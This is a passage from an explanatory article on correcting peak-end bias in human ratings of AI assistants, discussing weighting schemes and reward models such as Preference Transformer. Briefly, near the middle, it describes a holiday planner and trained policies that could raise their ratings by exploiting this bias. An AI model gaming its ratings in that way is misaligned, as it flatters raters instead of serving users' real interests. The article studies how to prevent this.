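| Reactions | 40 | 50 |
| Thumbs-ups among them | 20 | 40 |
| Weight of each reaction | 100 | 20 |

Last turns make up a fifth of the replies and more than half of the reactions. Without weights, 60 of the 90 reactions are thumbs-ups, or 67 per cent. With weights, each middle reaction counts five times as much as a last one, and the share of thumbs-ups is

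(20 × 100 + 40 × 20) / (40 × 100 + 50 × 20) = 56 per cent,

which is the true share of satisfactory replies.

The result is exact because only position affects clicking in this example. In practice, users may click after a concrete answer but not after a clarifying question at the same point in a conversation, or click more readily when they are pleased. To correct for that, developers need to know what the people who didn't click thought. They could find out by asking a small random sample of users, and comparing the answers with the log would show how often pleased users click after each kind of reply.

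Weights also can't separate the effects of two things that always occur together. If the assistant says goodbye in every last turn and nowhere else, developers can't tell whether users are reacting to the goodbye or to the end of the conversation. They would need some endings without a goodbye, which they could create by randomly leaving it out.

Rare clicks cause a further problem. If users reacted to only 0.1 per cent of middle replies, the 4,000 replies would produce about four reactions, each with a weight of 1,000. If one of those four users had pressed the other thumb, the estimate would change by 20 percentage points. Statisticians measure this loss of precision with the *effective sample size*,

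n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²,

where w is the weight of each reaction. The 90 reactions in the table are worth about 60 equally weighted ones. In the sparser case, 54 reactions are worth about 6. Developers can limit the noise by capping the weights, but this brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 200, middle turns in the sparser case would have 44 per cent of the total weight instead of the 80 per cent they should have.

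This correction accounts for when people click, but not for how they remember the conversation. If a thumbs-up under B's last reply reflects a peak–end impression of the whole conversation, a smaller weight reduces the click's influence but doesn't change that impression. If every user gives one rating at the end, the correction has no effect, because all the ratings come from the same position and get the same weight. When some users rate earlier, it does reduce the effect of memory a little, because it gives more weight to people who hadn't yet seen the ending.

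### Reward models that learn which moments count

A reward model can also estimate how much each moment contributed to a judgement. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, note that people are sensitive to remarkable moments and replace the sum-of-rewards assumption with a weighted sum:

P(clip 1 preferred to clip 2) = σ( Σ wₜ¹ r̂ₜ¹ − Σ wₜ² r̂ₜ² ).

The estimated reward at step t, r̂ₜ, can depend on everything up to that step. The step's weight, wₜ, can depend on the whole clip. The model learns both from people's choices. The weights in a clip add up to 1, so if someone judged B by its peak and end, its weights would be 0, 0, 0.5, 0 and 0.5.

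Kim and colleagues tested the model on simulated robots, using 100 to 1,000 of their own comparisons per task. The table shows how well controllers performed after training on different rewards. Scores for walking tasks are relative to an expert's, and scores for the robot arm are success rates in per cent.

| Task | Equal weights | Equal weights with memory | Learned weights | The task's true reward |
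|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The large gain in the maze may not come from the weights, since the three reward models also used different kinds of neural network. Preference Transformer did well even when a program made the comparisons by adding up rewards with equal weight. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model benefits from using the history of each clip, which would help regardless of how people weight moments.

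They also show a successful and a failed clip in which the weights rose sharply at important events, such as the robot turning towards its goal or flipping over. Those events largely determine what happens next, so a high weight on them could reflect good judgement rather than a quirk of memory.

Learning such weights doesn't remove a bias. A reward model that predicts peak–end ratings perfectly will still score B at 8.5, and a policy trained on that score will learn to favour peaks and endings. To remove the bias, the developer also has to replace the learned weights with equal ones afterwards. If the model has correctly learned that B's replies are worth 3, 3, 9, 3 and 8, giving each a weight of 0.2 lowers the score to 5.2.

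Preference Transformer already does something similar when it trains a controller, using the estimated rewards r̂ₜ and dropping the weights wₜ. But training the model only constrains the product of the two. A reply with a reward of 8 and a weight of 0.5 contributes as much as one with a reward of 16 and a weight of 0.25, so part of the bias can end up in the rewards and remain after the weights are dropped. Comparing many different conversations narrows down the possible combinations but doesn't fully determine them.

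Replies that people ignore when they rate a conversation are the hardest to value. If B's second reply has no weight, the rating contains no information about it, and the model has to rely on conversations in which a similar reply came last or stood out. That may work for factual answers, but clarifying questions are rarely the last reply or the high point, so their estimated value would be largely guesswork. Even a small number of ratings of individual turns would provide the missing information.

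### A reward model with a memory

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, take a different approach. *Multiple-instance learning* is a method for data in which only groups of items have labels and the model has to work out what each item contributed. In this case, the group is an episode and the items are its steps. The model keeps a hidden state h, a running memory of what has happened so far, and predicts the rating as

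rating = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, hₜ₊₁),

where s is the situation and a the action. The hidden state can stand for something in the world, such as whether a robot has picked up a key, or for something in the rater's mind, such as their mood.

Even the peak–end rule can be written as a sum of per-reply rewards if a hidden state keeps track of earlier replies. The state only needs to record the quality of the best reply so far and of the latest one. Each reply's reward is then the amount by which it changes the peak–end average.

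| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality in B | 3 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Peak–end average so far | 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 8.5 |
| Reward in B | 3 | 0 | 6 | −3 | 2.5 |
| Reward in A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rewards in B add up to 8.5, and those in A to 6. A reward model could therefore score every turn, fit the ratings perfectly and still contain the whole bias.

In tests on five simulated tasks, the method predicted ratings much better than a model without memory. In one task, treasure was worth something only if the robot had already collected a key, and the method's average squared error was 0.39, compared with 7.76 for the memoryless model. The method also tolerated many wrong labels. On nearly every measure, the researchers had to swap at least 30 per cent of the labels before it did as badly as the memoryless model did with perfect labels. But a program produced all the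 labels, so these tests don't show whether the method can recover the habits of human raters.

Early and colleagues give the example of a holiday planner trained on customers' star ratings. Once it has learned that customers judge by peaks and endings, it can earn more stars by spending more of the budget on key moments. In a footnote, they ask whether such a system should maximise ratings with or without this bias, and leave the answer to people with more relevant expertise. They argue that the reward model should represent the bias in either case. This is sensible, because developers can't remove an effect their model can't represent, but it also makes the bias easier to exploit. In the paper's set-up, the system being trained receives the hidden state as well as the reward, so it would have a record of how good the best moment had been so far.

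### Peak and drop, or steady decline

Developers might instead build the peak–end rule into a model. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) compares an assumption inspired by the rule with a simpler one, using 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and moved objects. They could stop the arm and guide it differently.

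The assumptions differed on how people's opinion of the robot had changed before they stopped it. Under the *steady decline* assumption, each step looked worse than the one before. Under the *peak-and-drop* assumption, the robot's behaviour seemed to improve up to some moment and then get worse. Nobody recorded that moment, so the model had to estimate it along with the value of each step.

| Test | Steady decline | Peak and drop |
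|---|---|---|
| Inferring the person's goal (error as KL divergence) | 0.159 | 0.239 |
| Predicting when the person would step in (average error) | 0.94 seconds | 1.11 seconds |

The steady-decline model did better on both tests, although the confidence intervals for the first overlap slightly. This is a reason not to assume a peak just because psychologists have found one elsewhere. It isn't evidence against the peak–end rule, because that rule describes how people judge an experience after it ends, and Wang and Fitzgerald modelled how people felt in the run-up to an intervention. Both models assume that people's opinion falls just before the intervention. The peak-and-drop model also had an extra quantity to estimate, which may have made it less accurate. Wang and Fitzgerald didn't use either model to train a robot.

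Under both assumptions, comparing only neighbouring steps worked better than comparing all pairs of earlier and later steps. Comparing only neighbouring replies seems reasonable for chat too. If a user complains after B's fourth reply, that suggests the fourth reply was worse than the third. A developer who assumed a steady decline would also wrongly conclude that the first reply, worth 3, was better than the third, worth 9.

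### When the ending deserves its weight

All of these methods can reduce the ending's influence too much when the ending is informative. Suppose a programmer gets replies worth 3, 3, 3, 3 and 9, and the last one fixes the bug. Another programmer gets replies worth 9, 3, 3, 3 and 3, and the code never works. Weighting the replies equally gives both conversations the same score, 4.2.

| Remedy | What it loses if the outcome matters |
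|---|---|
| Questions at random turns | Early raters can't know whether the advice will work |
| Showing the record | Little, because the record includes the outcome |
| Training raters to average | Raters ignore a late reply that made up for earlier failures |
| Weighting by position | A last reply that solves the problem counts like any other turn |
| Replacing learned weights | Justified weight on the ending disappears along with the bias |

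Developers could avoid this by measuring the outcome separately. For example, they could combine the average quality of the turns with a score of 1 if users got what they came for and 0 if they didn't:

score = mean quality of the turns + k · outcome.

With k = 4, the first programmer's conversation scores 8.2 and the second's 4.2. The developer can't estimate k from the data, because k reflects how much they value a solved problem compared with pleasant or competent help along the way. For a chat about films, k might be close to zero.

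The outcome question works best once users have had time to learn how things turned out, as in the shopping experiment where people rated again after finding out what they had bought. If users answer right after a warm goodbye, it may influence their answer. For code, developers can run the tests instead of asking users.
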